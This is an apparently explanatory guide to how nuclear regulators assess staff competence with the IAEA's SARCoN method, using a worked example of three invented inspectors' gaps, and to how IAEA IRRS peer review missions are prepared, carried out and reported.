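The IAEA says that rating positions directly is faster but shallower. It also says that the tasks in a position usually need the same level of a given competence, and that differences arise mainly in inspection. When the tasks need the same level, a manager loses little by rating the post directly. But the invented inspector's tasks need different levels in all five areas, so a manager who rated the post as a whole might think of the inspector's typical day and enter Basic for legal knowledge. Even if the manager got the profile right, the regulator would have no record of which task required each High rating, so it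 would not know which tasks to reassign if it could not fill the post.

Finally, a regulator can write profiles for units, individuals or both. Individual profiles are more explicit and help with recruitment and moving staff between posts, but managers must revise them whenever someone's tasks change. Managers can use the same highest-level rule for a unit, where several Highs are less of a problem because different people can supply them. But a unit profile does not show how many people need each level. An inspection unit that requires High in specialized science could meet the requirement with one software expert, even if it had enough work for three or the expert was about to retire. The regulator would have to combine the profile with its workload estimate to notice the shortage.

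### The 2019 version for radiation facilities

The 2019 version, for regulators of radiation facilities such as hospitals, keeps the same steps and highest-level rule. The IAEA mainly changed the questionnaire's content and the definitions of the levels. It reported that regulators had found the 2015 version useful, but it named none of them and gave no results.

The new questionnaire has 211 items. Technical items fall from 46 to 26, because a regulator of hospitals does not need to know reactor physics or severe accident analysis. The IAEA added items on radiotherapy and nuclear medicine, the exposure of air crews to cosmic radiation, and the security of radioactive sources. It dropped the items on using computers. Personal and behavioural items rise from 59 to 71, with new ones on communicating in a crisis and dealing with difficult people. Area 3.2 becomes "Notification and authorization",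 because operators only have to notify the regulator of some low-risk uses of radiation.

The model still has 18 areas, but the IAEA's questionnaire defines the levels for applied and specialized science (2.2 and 2.3) together. High here means an advanced or specialized degree and extensive experience, and the person no longer has to be a recognized expert. Medium means an advanced or specialized degree with limited experience. The 2015 definition of Medium also covered experienced practitioners without an advanced degree, but the 2019 one does not, so a technician who had spent 20 years calibrating radiation instruments but had no such degree would not fit any of the new levels well.

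In 2019 the IAEA also stated explicitly that each level includes the ones below it, and it extended High to novel cases. In legal basis, High now means giving legal advice on regulatory matters, whereas in 2015 it meant handling complex legal questions in one's own work. The invented inspector would practically have to be a lawyer to meet the 2019 definition.

The method is easier to follow in the 2019 document, which has partly completed templates, than in the 2015 one, where most templates are blank or abstract. But the 2019 document's example levels do not always match the definitions. One sample task is to develop guidance on the design of medical facilities that use radiation for diagnosis. The IAEA rates this task only Basic in area 3.5, development of regulations and guides, although Basic in that area covers revising existing documents and not drafting new ones.

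A regulator responsible for both reactors and hospitals can use the two documents together, as the IAEA suggests, but it will have to choose one set of definitions for the levels. Otherwise, a High in specialized science would mean a recognised expert for its reactor units but a well-qualified specialist with long experience for its medical units.

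## Measuring the staff and closing the gaps

Process 2 of SARCoN begins once the competence profiles are written. Managers compare the profiles with what the staff can do and decide how to deal with any shortfall. The IAEA supplies software that gathers the ratings and calculates the gaps, although the arithmetic is simple enough for a spreadsheet.

### Rating the staff

Staff first rate their own competence in every area, or on every questionnaire item if the regulator chose the more detailed version. They see how each level is defined but not which levels their posts require. The IAEA recommends withholding the required levels to avoid bias, since an inspector who knows that her post needs a High in inspection may be reluctant to rate herself Medium.

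In its 2015 document, the IAEA also recommends that managers rate their staff, and that managers and staff then compare and discuss their ratings. Suppose an inspector has a degree in electrical engineering but no training or practice in the speciality. He rates himself Medium in specialized science, and his manager rates him Basic. Under the definitions, the manager is right, because a graduate without training or practice is at Basic level. In another case, the manager might not know about work the inspector did in an earlier job. The IAEA does not say whose rating stands if they still disagree.

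The IAEA's 2019 version for radiation facilities does not require managers to produce their own ratings, only to make sure that staff have applied the definitions consistently and to discuss the results. A separate rating is a better check, particularly if the manager writes it down before seeing the employee's, because people who start from someone else's figure tend to stay close to it.

Regulators can also collect the ratings through interviews or from groups, according to Zimmermann's IAEA slides, *Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competences (SARCON)*. The IAEA's Safety Report 79 suggests that a team whose members do similar work can give one combined rating, and that personal performance reviews are a useful source of information. A team rating saves time but doesn't show which members need training.

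### From ratings to gaps

The next step is to convert the levels to numbers, with 1 for Basic, 2 for Medium and 3 for High. The gap in an area is the required level minus the existing level, or zero if the existing level is higher.

The IAEA uses 0 for "not applicable" and assigns no number to "None". A regulator could reasonably count "None" as 0 when rating staff, but a new recruit with no competence in an area that needs High would then have a gap of 3, while the largest gap on the IAEA's sample chart is 2. The regulator should decide how to score "None" before it starts, or different units may score their recruits differently.

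The inspector's post invented in the previous section requires High competence in three areas and Medium in two. Suppose three people, A, B and C, hold this post and have agreed on the following ratings with their manager.

| Area | Required | A | B | C | Staff with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Legal basis | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.3 Specialized science and technology | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
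| 3.3 Inspection | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3.4 Enforcement | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4.3 Communication | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total gap** | | **2** | **3** | **4** | |

B is better at communication than the post requires. Counting this surplus would reduce his total from 3 to 2, but speaking well in public meetings does not help him find a fault in a plant's control software. The surplus is still worth recording because B could coach C, who has a gap in communication.

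The IAEA recommends prioritizing gaps by how much they matter to the regulator's functions, and Safety Report 79 adds their importance to safety. The totals are a poor guide to these priorities. A has the smallest total, but with only Basic competence in enforcement, she may not be able to tell a major violation from a minor one when she drafts a letter. The regulator might reasonably address that before C's weakness in communication, although C has the largest total.

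SARCoN also allows a regulator to rate a whole unit. If the head of this unit recorded the best level that anyone has in each area, the unit would score 3, 3, 3, 2 and 3, with no gap, even though none of its three members meets the profile. A is the only one with a High in specialized science, so if she left, nobody in the unit could review a control system on their own. A regulator that scores its units should therefore also record how many people reach the required level in each area. The IAEA gives the training coordinator a similar task, which is to count the people with each gap and combine the results into a map for the whole organization.

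### Moving tasks before training people

The unit can close most of its gaps by reassigning work, without training anyone. All three inspectors currently lead routine inspections, review control systems and draft enforcement letters. If only A reviewed control systems, B and C would need just a Medium in specialized science. B's gap in that area would fall from 2 to 1, and C's would disappear.

The unit could go further and give all the letters to B, who already has the legal and enforcement competence the letters require. A and C would then need only Basic levels in both areas.

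| Who does what | A's gap | B's gap | C's gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone does all three tasks | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Only A reviews control systems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Only A reviews control systems, and only B drafts letters | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

What remains is for B to improve in specialized science and inspection, and for C to improve in communication.

However, the unit becomes more fragile. Under the last arrangement, the reviews stop if A is ill and the letters stop if B is, and no colleague is learning either task. The gap total doesn't reflect this risk, since it is lowest when the unit depends most on individuals. A unit that reallocates tasks would be wise to train a deputy for each one, even though the profiles no longer require it.

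Safety Report 79 recommends considering reorganization when individuals or units have gaps but the regulator as a whole does not. The IAEA warns that reorganizing is always challenging and calls for open discussion with everyone affected. Staff may not want a task they are competent to do. In the example, B may have become an inspector to visit plants rather than write letters.

### A lack of competence or a lack of people

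Before choosing a remedy, managers need to know whether a gap comes from a lack of competence or a lack of staff. The IAEA tells them to find out but does not explain how. The ratings alone cannot show which it is, because they do not include the workload.

One way is to ask whether the work would get done if everyone in the unit met the profile. Suppose control-system reviews take 1,000 hours a year and A, like the other staff of the invented regulator, has 1,320 productive hours. She can do all the reviews and some inspections. If the plants then decide to replace their old control systems, the reviews might take 2,000 hours a year, which is 680 more than A could supply even if she did nothing else. Her ratings and the gap chart would stay the same. The unit could train C to help her, but it would still be short of people because somebody would have to take over C's inspections.

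Now suppose the workload stays at 1,000 hours, but A retires and the regulator immediately replaces her with a new graduate. The unit still has three people and enough hours, but none of them can do the reviews. It is short of competence, and hiring a second graduate would not help.

Records of past work can help show whether a unit needs more people or more competent ones. If its reviews arrive late but other specialists find them sound, it probably needs more people. Reviews that arrive on time but miss faults found later probably indicate a lack of competence. Some cases are harder to classify, because overworked specialists also make mistakes and inexperienced ones take longer. A regulator that compares its gap map with its workload estimate is less likely to send staff on courses when it actually needs to fill a vacancy.

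### How much weight the ratings can bear

The ratings depend heavily on people's judgement of themselves. Psychologists have often compared people's ratings of their own abilities with their measured performance, and have generally found only a modest correlation. The correlation tends to be stronger for specific abilities on which people get clear feedback. Inspectors often lack such feedback, because a fault they miss may never cause an accident or be noticed. A regulator cannot determine how large the errors in its own ratings are from research on other groups, such as students and doctors, and the IAEA does not report having compared SARCoN ratings with measured performance.

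Small errors in self-ratings can change the results. If B had overrated himself by one level in legal basis and C had underrated herself by one, their true totals would be 4 and 3 instead of 3 and 4. A regulator that gave the first training place to the person with the larger total would have given it to C instead of B.

Hiding the required levels only partly removes one source of bias. A lead inspector can guess that her post needs a High in inspection. When the regulator repeats the exercise, she will also remember the gaps she discussed with her manager the first time. Staff have other reasons to rate themselves inaccurately. The regulator may use the results to reassign tasks, so someone who enjoys a task has a reason to rate himself highly in it, while someone who wants to go on a course has a reason to rate himself low. The IAEA says that the role of staff is to make an "honest" self-assessment,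 but it does not explain how to encourage one.

The manager's rating helps most where the manager has seen the employee at work, for example in meetings or on inspections. It helps less with ratings of technical knowledge, which the unit depends on most, because the manager may know less than the staff and be unable to tell whether A deserves her High in specialized science.

Adding up the gaps also assumes that the steps between Basic, Medium and High are equal, which nobody has shown. Suppose one inspector is at Basic in two areas that need Medium, while another is at Medium in one area that needs High. Their totals are 2 and 1, but going from Medium to High may take much longer. The IAEA's Safety Report 79 notes that staff are expected to need several years to acquire competence in specialized technology, and that some regulators have found that becoming a senior specialist can take several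 more. If High counted as 5 instead of 3, the totals would be 2 and 3, and the second inspector would seem to need more help. The order of A, B and C stays the same however the levels are numbered, as long as a higher level gets a higher number, but the order of other staff could change.

Averages make the problem worse because they can hide a large gap. A sample chart in the 2019 document shows the average gap for each quadrant. If an inspector had a gap of 2 in control systems and no other gap among the 46 technical items of the 2015 questionnaire, the quadrant's average would be about 0.04. This would be almost invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 2, even if the post existed mainly to cover control systems. A list of the individual gaps and a count of the people who fall short in each area are both more useful than an average.

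The required levels are also a matter of judgement, and an error in them affects everyone in the post. If the manager had decided that enforcement letters needed only a Medium in legal basis, A's gap in that area would disappear, C's would halve, and the total for the three inspectors would fall from 9 to 7. A regulator that wanted to look better could deliberately lower the required levels without anyone answering dishonestly about themselves.

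SARCoN's most serious limitation is that it does not test anyone's work. Safety Report 79 defines a skill as the learned capacity to perform a task to a specified standard, but nobody performs a task during Process 2. C and her manager may both believe that she can lead an inspection without either of them checking whether her last five inspections missed anything.

Some regulators test their staff. Indonesia's nuclear regulator, BAPETEN, requires inspectors of radiation facilities to pass a test before it appoints them as junior inspectors. According to BAPETEN's *Junior Inspector Competency Test for Radiation Facilities and Radioactive Materials* (2024), 18 intern inspectors took the test over two days in May 2024, with a senior inspector as lead examiner. The test isn't part of SARCoN, but a regulator could use one like it to check the ratings of new staff.

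A regulator could also add checks to SARCoN that take less work. It could ask staff to support each High rating with an example, such as a safety review they led. It could remove the names from a few old inspection reports and ask an experienced inspector from another unit to grade them. For technical ratings, it could ask a specialist from a technical support organization or another country's regulator to interview the person being rated. Checking all 220 items this way would take too long, but it would be manageable for the few areas where a wrong rating could be dangerous.

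These assessments would still miss some things. Marking an inspector's report shows how well she wrote up the problems she found, but not whether she missed others. A regulator also cannot observe how its staff would handle a severe accident, although an exercise gives some idea. In-house examiners may share the blind spots of the people they examine. BAPETEN has discussed certifying its inspectors under a nationally and internationally recognized scheme, which might reduce this problem if the examiners came from outside.

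Because of these weaknesses, SARCoN is more useful for planning than for proving that staff are competent. It can help a manager notice that nobody in the unit can stand in for A. But if a regulator reports no gaps, that shows only that its staff and managers believe the staff meet requirements the managers wrote.

### Choosing how to fill a gap

Safety Report 79 lists training, recruitment, outside support and participation in knowledge networks as ways to acquire competence besides reallocating tasks. The choice depends mainly on how soon the regulator needs the competence, how long it will need it, and whether its current staff could learn it in time.

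Training suits gaps that existing staff can close before the work is due. C could probably learn to speak clearly to licensees within a year, with coaching from B and some practice. B could not get from Basic to High in specialized science in time for a review due next spring. The IAEA warns that training alone cannot ensure competence, and says development plans should include work experience and refresher courses.

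The IAEA recommends recruitment particularly for long-term gaps. A regulator can hire graduates and train them, or hire experienced people from industry. Experienced recruits need less technical training, but the IAEA notes that they may bring views on safety that the regulator has to correct. The regulator should also avoid putting them straight into roles that might compromise its independence, such as inspecting their former employer. They are likely to be weaker in the legal and regulatory areas (quadrants 1 and 3), so recruiting from industry would suit A's post if she leaves better than a post that involves writing enforcement letters, for which it is a poor option.

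Outside support is useful when the regulator needs expertise quickly or only occasionally. But a regulator has to be an intelligent customer, so outside support works better for adding to A's hours than for replacing her. Without her, nobody in the unit could judge a contractor's results. The unit could contract out the extra 680 hours of reviews if A stayed and gave up some of her own reviewing time to supervise the work.

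Knowledge networks connect regulators with each other and with universities, professional bodies and technical support organizations. The Asian Nuclear Safety Network, for example, has a group on education and training whose members share teaching materials and hold online seminars. A might learn through such a network how another regulator reviewed the same control software and which faults it found. Networks are an inexpensive source of knowledge, but they do not supply staff. Their members also may not be able to share an operator's confidential documents.

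A regulator often needs several of these methods for one gap. If A plans to retire in four years, the regulator could start training C now, look for an experienced recruit in case C does not reach High in time, and arrange a contract for the busiest periods while A is still there to manage it.

### The systematic approach to training

When a regulator decides to fill a gap by training, the IAEA recommends the systematic approach to training, whose five phases are analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. The approach is meant to base courses on what people need for their jobs rather than on what happens to be available. B, for example, is at Medium in inspection, but the post needs someone who can develop inspection programmes and supervise others.

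In the **analysis** phase, the training coordinator and B's manager work out what he has to learn. The gap of 1 means only that he is one level short. They might find that he plans inspections well but has never led a team or checked whether an operator has corrected earlier violations.

In the **design** phase, they turn these needs into learning objectives and decide how they will judge whether B has met them. "Leads a three-day inspection of a plant's cooling systems, and identifies which earlier violations the operator has corrected" is easier to judge than "Understands team leadership". They also choose the training methods. The IAEA considers classroom teaching probably the most effective method for comprehensive training, but relatively expensive. Distance learning costs less but relies on the trainee's motivation. Neither is likely to cover everything an inspector must be able to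 do, so on-the-job training is a critical part of the programme.

In the **development** phase, the trainers prepare the materials, the instructors' manuals and the tools for evaluating B. A regulator can buy a commercial course, but the IAEA advises care because such courses often take an operator's point of view. An operator's course on cooling systems might teach B how to run them rather than how to check whether someone else is running them safely. Many regulators therefore prefer to have their own experienced staff teach.

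During **implementation**, B studies the regulator's procedures, then watches C lead an inspection. He assists her on the next one and leads the third while she observes. The IAEA warns supervisors not to treat a trainee merely as extra labour, which would be tempting in a unit of three people. At the end, they write a report on what he has achieved and what he still has to learn.

The last phase, **evaluation**, is the weakest in the IAEA's account. Safety Report 79 lists five sources of feedback: the trainees' opinion of the course, their opinion of their own improvement, the trainers' opinion, line managers, and interested parties such as the facilities the regulator oversees. All five rely on opinion, and a plant's managers might prefer an inspector who finds fewer problems. The tools from the development phase can provide firmer evidence if they involve a real task, as in B's third inspection,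 but if they are only questionnaires, the regulator will be checking one self-rating against another.

A regulator can also adopt the systematic approach on paper without following it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the companies it licenses to train their staff systematically, and its guidance for inspectors describes the five-phase approach as current good practice. ONR's *Springfields Works inspection ID 54107* (2026) records a visit to a nuclear fuel manufacturer. The company explained how its arrangements matched a corporate procedure for systematic training, but it did not provide evidence that it was applying the approach robustly. The inspector gave it an amber rating and asked for an improvement plan. Although this company is an operator, it would be worth asking regulators too for the training records of particular people, as well as the procedure.

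### What regulators have reported about SARCoN

The IAEA says on its website that regulators have used SARCoN "extensively". *Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competences (SARCON)* (Gil Martin, 2016), a set of slides for a workshop in Rabat, says that many regulators had used it successfully, at different levels of detail, and describes two main uses. Countries starting a nuclear power programme mainly used the competence profiles, to plan their workforce and recruit staff. Countries with operating plants used the competence gaps they found to decide whether to train, reorganize, recruit or buy in expertise.

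This division makes sense because a new regulator has few staff to rate and many posts to fill. Gil Martin also pointed out that a regulator doesn't have to use the whole method, and that for many countries just writing profiles would be an improvement.

His slides include a table from an unnamed organization that assigns tasks to about 30 positions, with as many as 22 tasks in one position. The task numbers run up to 212, and many tasks appear under several positions. A manager who wants to take a task away from one position can use a table like this to see which others already include it.

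The best described case comes from Latin America and Spain, whose regulators share the Ibero-American Forum of Radiological and Nuclear Regulatory Agencies. The IAEA reports that a team from the forum developed practical training guidelines for the region, and that the team's feedback contributed to both Safety Report 79 and SARCoN. According to Gil Martin, a project in the region called CREaN used SARCoN to draw up common competence profiles, which gave the countries a basis for assessing their training needs together, setting priorities for regional support, and finding IAEA and regional resources to fill the gaps. Such cooperation could help small regulators in particular, because five countries that each need to train one specialist can share a course that none could justify alone.

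Gil Martin called the project a success, but he did not say how many staff it assessed, how many gaps it found or how many of those gaps the countries closed. He also named no regulator whose staff had improved after it used the method. His account therefore supports the claim that regulators find SARCoN useful for planning, but not the stronger claim that it makes them more competent. To test the stronger claim, a regulator would have to publish its gaps before and after a round of training, along with an independent measure of its work, such as the proportion of known faults that its reviewers find in a sample safety analysis.

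### Repeating the assessment

In Process 3, the regulator repeats the assessment to see whether its remedies have worked and whether its needs have changed. In 2015 the IAEA described a review every three years as normally good practice, and Zimmermann and Gil Martin recommend the same interval. The 2019 document no longer gives a number of years, and says instead that the timing depends on the regulator's resources and on events such as new technology, changes in the law, reorganization and recruitment.

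Without a fixed interval, a busy regulator may keep putting the review off. But three years is too long to wait after some events. If A left four months after an assessment, the gap chart would include a departed specialist for the 32 months until the next assessment. A regulator can avoid both problems by keeping a regular date for the full review and reassessing a unit whenever it loses someone, takes on a new function or acquires a new kind of facility to oversee.

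The two sets of results also need to be compared with care, because the total gap can change for reasons other than training. Suppose that over three years B and C each reduce their gap by 2, leaving B's at 1 and C's at 2. A leaves, and her replacement is at Medium in specialized science and Basic in the other four areas, which gives a gap of 7. The unit's total rises from 9 to 10 even though the training worked. The total can also fall without any gain in competence if managers lower the required levels or staff rate themselves more generously. To separate these effects, the regulator should keep the earlier profiles and definitions, follow the same people from one assessment to the next, and count newcomers separately.

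## Preparing and carrying out a peer review mission

SARCoN relies on a regulator's own staff and managers to judge what they can do, whereas an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission uses experienced staff from other countries' regulators. They review the whole regulatory system, from the nuclear law to emergency planning, in about two weeks, so staffing is one of many subjects they cover. The IAEA set up the IRRS in 2006 to replace several partly overlapping review services, and had carried out 149 missions by the end of 2024, according to its *IRRS home* web page.

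Missions follow the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), number 37 in the agency's Services Series. The agency has marked the previous edition, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines for the Preparation and Conduct* (2013), as superseded. The 2018 edition's publication page has no such notice, so that edition appears to be current.

### Who has to host a mission

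A mission takes place only if the host asks for one. The IAEA may suggest that a country would benefit, and may send it a draft proposal, but the country can decline. The agency considers it good practice for countries to host a full mission every ten years, with a follow-up two to four years after each. The IAEA has also hosted a mission itself, in which ten senior experts reviewed how it regulates its own radiation safety, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*.

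European Union members have less choice, because Article 8e of the EU's Nuclear Safety Directive requires each of them to assess its own regulatory system and invite an international peer review at least once every ten years. Directive 2014/87/Euratom added this article, although the original 2009 directive had a similar duty in Article 9(3). EU law does not require the review to be an IRRS mission, but two IAEA officials said in NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* that the service had become the "preferred choice" of EU states.

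### The request and the scope

The whole process takes several years. The table gives the usual timing under the 2018 guidelines.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2–3 years before the mission | The government sends the IAEA a formal request |
| 12–18 months before | The IAEA explains the process at an information meeting, if the host wants one |
| 6–9 months before | The team leader and the host agree the scope at a preparatory meeting |
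| 2 months before | The host submits its self-assessment and other documents |
| 2 weeks before | Reviewers send in their first impressions |
| 9–15 days | The team visits the host country |
| Within 2 months of receiving the host's comments | The IAEA aims to issue the final report |
| 2–4 years after the mission | A follow-up team checks progress |
| 10 years after | The host invites a new full mission |

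A full mission covers ten core modules. Modules 1 to 4 deal with the government's responsibilities, international cooperation, the regulator's organization and its management system. Modules 5 to 9 deal with the five kinds of regulatory work described earlier, and Module 10 deals with emergencies. The host can add a module on nuclear security, and countries that are starting a nuclear power programme can add one based on the safety guide SSG-16. The team and the host also discuss wider policy issues, such as how to replace an ageing workforce.

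The review covers every agency with regulatory responsibilities, which can be a large group. Uzbekistan's meeting with IAEA experts before its mission included the ministries of health, defence and ecology, the customs committee and several other bodies, according to the Government of Uzbekistan's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) in Radiation and Nuclear Safety* (2025). A country that wants to exclude an agency or type of facility has to ask formally, and the IAEA treats the visit as a limited-scope mission unless the exclusion is minor and low-risk. Without this rule, a government could invite reviewers to its well-staffed reactor regulator and leave out an understaffed agency that inspects hospitals.

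Some hosts need help understanding the mission they have agreed to. Thailand's regulator, OAP, used its information meeting to discuss the mission's scope and introduce staff to the self-assessment.

At a preparatory meeting, which usually lasts two days, the team leader and an IAEA coordinator agree the terms of reference with the regulator's senior managers. The terms cover the dates, scope, documents and follow-up. The host appoints a liaison officer to organise its side of the mission and, for each subject, a senior member of staff as the reviewers' main contact.

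### The self-assessment

The host must assess itself before the mission. The IAEA describes the mission as a "peer verification of the host's self-assessment findings", so reviewers start with the host's account and look for evidence that confirms or contradicts it.

The IAEA provides a self-assessment method called SARIS, the Self-Assessment of Regulatory Infrastructure for Safety, and an online version of its software, eSARIS. The host organises the work, then answers a set of questions for each module and attaches documents as evidence. The questions come from the IAEA's safety requirements and cover both whether a rule exists and whether the regulator applies it. Staff then compare the answers with the requirements and write an initial action plan for any shortcomings. The last phase, carrying out the plan, can continue after the mission.

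The work often takes nine months or more. In response to users' complaints and suggestions, the IAEA has shortened the question sets and matched them more closely to the mission guidelines, according to *Updated Self-assessment Tool Helps Countries Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety*.

SARIS covers the entire regulatory system, while SARCoN covers only staff competence. A regulator that has used SARCoN could attach its competence profiles and a summary of its gaps to its SARIS answers on Requirement 18.

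Hosts have a reason to be candid about problems such as a staff shortage. If the self-assessment and action plan already include the shortage, the reviewers say so in their report. They still make a recommendation if it breaches a requirement, but readers can see that the regulator had found the problem itself and begun to deal with it.

### The advance documents

Two months before the mission, the host sends the IAEA its self-assessment, its action plan, a summary and supporting documents. Missions take place in English, so many hosts also have to translate their main laws and procedures. If the material is too poor to review, the IAEA can postpone the mission as a last resort.

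Several of the documents bear on staffing:

- an organization chart, staff numbers and "a demonstration of the sufficiency" of the regulator's resources
- a list of staff and their functions
- a training plan with staff qualifications, the training they have had and the training they still need
- the inspections and authorizations of the past year, and those planned for the next

The first item puts the burden of proof on the host, as Requirement 18 does. The last lets reviewers test the host's claim. If a regulator says it has enough inspectors but finished only three quarters of its planned inspections, the reviewers will want to know why.

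### Choosing the reviewers

The IAEA's standard team, including its own staff, has 12 members for a country with no nuclear power plants, 16 for one with fewer than five reactors and 21 for one with five or more. It can send more people, and China received a 24-member team, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*.

A senior regulator from another country leads the team. Most other members are also current regulators, and the rest are IAEA staff and consultants. According to the IAEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency occasionally recruits from technical support organizations. It invites experts by name or asks governments for people with particular expertise. Ideally, at least half of the reviewers have taken part in a mission before, as reviewers or as hosts. Newcomers can attend a training course. The IAEA reports that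 120 people have completed it and joined its pool of experts.

The main safeguard against conflicts of interest is that nobody from the host country may join the team. The IAEA also makes the final selection, after consulting the host, and is supposed to watch for conflicts when it does. But it works with the host to recruit the team leader, and the guidelines do not define a conflict of interest, leaving it unclear, for example, whether someone who recently advised the host's regulator could review it.

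Reviewers study the documents on their subjects and send first impressions to the team leader at least two weeks before the mission. They may also start drafting their parts of the report. This saves time later, but they may write some of the text before they have interviewed anyone.

### Two weeks in the host country

The IAEA's model programme starts on a Sunday afternoon, when the reviewers meet and compare first impressions. On Monday morning, they meet government officials and the regulator's managers. The team leader explains that the mission is a peer review and "not an inspection or audit". Interviews start after lunch.

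Reviewers talk to the regulator's staff and managers, ministry officials, technical support organizations and the companies the regulator oversees. The IAEA wants these conversations to be an exchange of views rather than an interrogation, and encourages reviewers to ask for examples of work. On staffing, a reviewer might ask the head of inspection which visits she postponed last year, or ask a reactor specialist to show how he checked a contractor's calculation. On Tuesday, the team leader and the reviewers of Modules 1 to 3 visit the ministry, where they can ask about the regulator's budget.

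Some of the team visit a nuclear plant or hospital to watch the regulator's inspectors at work. They do not judge whether the facility is safe. The IAEA lists the inspectors' "knowledge, skills and abilities" among the things reviewers may learn about on these visits. The reviewers also interview the facility's managers, preferably without the regulator in the room, because a manager may not want to complain about slow licensing decisions in front of the regulator's staff.

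At the end of each day, the whole team meets for about an hour. These meetings help the team assess staffing because evidence about it often turns up in the review of other subjects. For example, the licensing reviewers may have heard that safety reviews are late, while the inspection reviewers have found that the regulator cancelled visits. Together, these findings point to a staff shortage that neither group could have established alone. The host's liaison officer also attends, so the regulator is likely to learn of criticism early.

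Reviewers have only about 17 hours for interviews and site visits before they hand in their first written findings on Wednesday afternoon. In the standard division of work, the group that covers staffing also covers the rest of the regulator's organization, its management system and the way it develops regulations. Reviewers can hold more interviews on Thursday and Friday, but by then they are also writing the report.

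### Which modules cover staffing

Staffing has its own heading, 3.3, under which reviewers compare the regulator with Requirement 18. Four other parts of the review also bear on it:

| Part of the review | What it can add |
|---|---|
| 1.3 Establishment of the regulator | Whether the government gives it enough money and posts |
| 1.10 Competence for safety | Whether the country trains enough specialists |
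| 3.1 Organization and resources | Whether managers put staff where the work is |
| 3.4 Advisory bodies and support organizations | Whether the regulator can judge the outside advice it buys |

These distinctions help the team decide who should solve the problem. A regulator cannot hire people if the finance ministry refuses to pay for them, and neither body can quickly fix a lack of university courses in reactor physics.

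### The three kinds of finding

The team must make a **recommendation** if the host does not meet a safety requirement because an arrangement is missing, incomplete, or documented but not carried out properly. The team names the responsible organization and states what it "should" do.

In a **suggestion**, the team proposes an improvement that the host does not need to make in order to comply. The team can base it on a safety requirement or a safety guide, and writes that the organization "should consider" it. One example the IAEA gives is a more efficient way of using existing staff.

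A **good practice** has to do more than meet the requirements. It must be better than what reviewers generally see elsewhere, and worth copying. For example, the 2019 mission to Britain praised the Office for Nuclear Regulation's matrix management structure. In a matrix structure, specialists usually answer to both the head of their discipline and the manager of their current project. According to the UK Government's *IRRS government response to 2020 mission report*, the regulator's structure allocated resources effectively and improved hiring, training and planning.

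### How evidence becomes a finding

Each finding in the team's report has three parts: an observation, its basis in the IAEA standards, and the recommendation, suggestion or good practice. The hypothetical regulator from the earlier staffing calculation can illustrate how the team gets from one part to the next. It has 16 qualified staff, and the government has just approved two more reactors.

The reviewer reads the documents first. The regulator's human resources plan dates from before the government's decision, and the inspection records show that staff carried out 31 of the 40 inspections planned for last year. In an interview, the head of inspection explains that she lent two inspectors to the team reviewing the construction licence. The manager of an operating plant says he has waited five months for a decision on a new pump.

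The evidence is all consistent with a shortage of staff, although the plant manager's application may have been poor and the regulator may have had good reasons to postpone inspections. The outdated plan is a breach in itself, because paragraph 4.11 calls for a plan that gives the number of staff needed for all the regulator's functions. The reviewer takes the finding to the daily meeting, and the team agrees on the first entry below. The second entry shows what the team might write if the plan were up to date and the regulator had enough staff.

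| | Recommendation | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **Observation** | The human resources plan does not cover the two new reactors, and the regulator did not complete its inspection programme | The plan is adequate, but managers update it only when the government approves a new facility |
| **Basis** | GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1), Requirement 18 and paragraph 4.11 | GSG-12, which recommends that managers review staffing regularly |
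| **Wording** | The regulatory body should revise its human resources plan to cover the new reactors, and recruit and train staff accordingly | The regulatory body should consider updating its plan every year |

If the regulator had already revised its plan but the finance ministry had refused to fund the posts, the recommendation would begin "The Government should". It would be based on Requirement 3, under which the government must provide the regulator with the competence and resources it needs.

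The team that visited China said that the regulator's staffing must keep up with the country's fast-growing nuclear industry, World Nuclear News reported. Under Requirement 18, staff must likewise be "commensurate" with the number and nature of the facilities.

### What the team does not do

The IAEA's procedure does not include testing individual staff. Reviewers may watch an inspector at work and form an opinion of her, but they do not give her an exam, interview her against a competence profile or check whether her past inspections missed anything. If a regulator says that its only software specialist is an expert, the team will probably see his CV and talk to him, but it may have nobody able to judge whether he is right about a difficult case.

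The host has to demonstrate that it has enough staff. The reviewers judge whether the demonstration is convincing, but they don't recalculate the workload themselves. In the invented example, they could see that the plan left out two reactors without calculating that the regulator needed 20 qualified people. They would be less likely to notice that a plan assumed too many productive hours per person.

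Finally, the team does not give a grade. The IAEA considers that there is no absolute measure of whether a regulatory system is adequate, and warns that the number of findings does not show how one regulator compares with another. Lithuania received 5 recommendations and 8 suggestions in 2026, while Britain received 24 and 19 in 2019. Britain has far more nuclear facilities and more agencies to review, and the two teams had different members, so these figures do not show that Lithuania has the better regulator.

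### Agreeing and publishing the report

The reviewers finish their draft over the first weekend and discuss it with their contacts at the regulator on the second Monday. The host receives the full draft on Tuesday and returns written comments by Wednesday lunchtime. It may correct facts, but the team decides on the findings. In practice the host has some influence before this point, because the IAEA encourages reviewers to share provisional findings early and expects the team leader to make sure the government can realistically carry out any recommendations.

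On the last day, the team leader presents the main findings at an exit meeting and the IAEA issues a press release. The host keeps a copy of the preliminary report and can send further factual corrections over the following weeks, but it can no longer change the recommendations and suggestions.

For the first 90 days after the IAEA sends the host the final report, the host decides who else may see it. After that, the IAEA publishes the report unless the host asks it not to.

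Many hosts publish sooner. Lithuania's mission ended on 29 May 2026, and its regulator, VATESI, announced the report's publication on 20 July in *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026). After Britain's October 2019 mission, the government planned to publish the report the following February if ministers agreed, according to ONR's *Regulating the regulators* (2019).

### Who pays

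In its guidelines, the IAEA does not set a standard price for a mission or specify who must pay. Its coordinator agrees with the host on the source of funding during preparations. An IAEA assistant then estimates the cost, arranges for the agency to receive the money from outside its regular budget, and afterwards sends an invoice or returns any unspent money.

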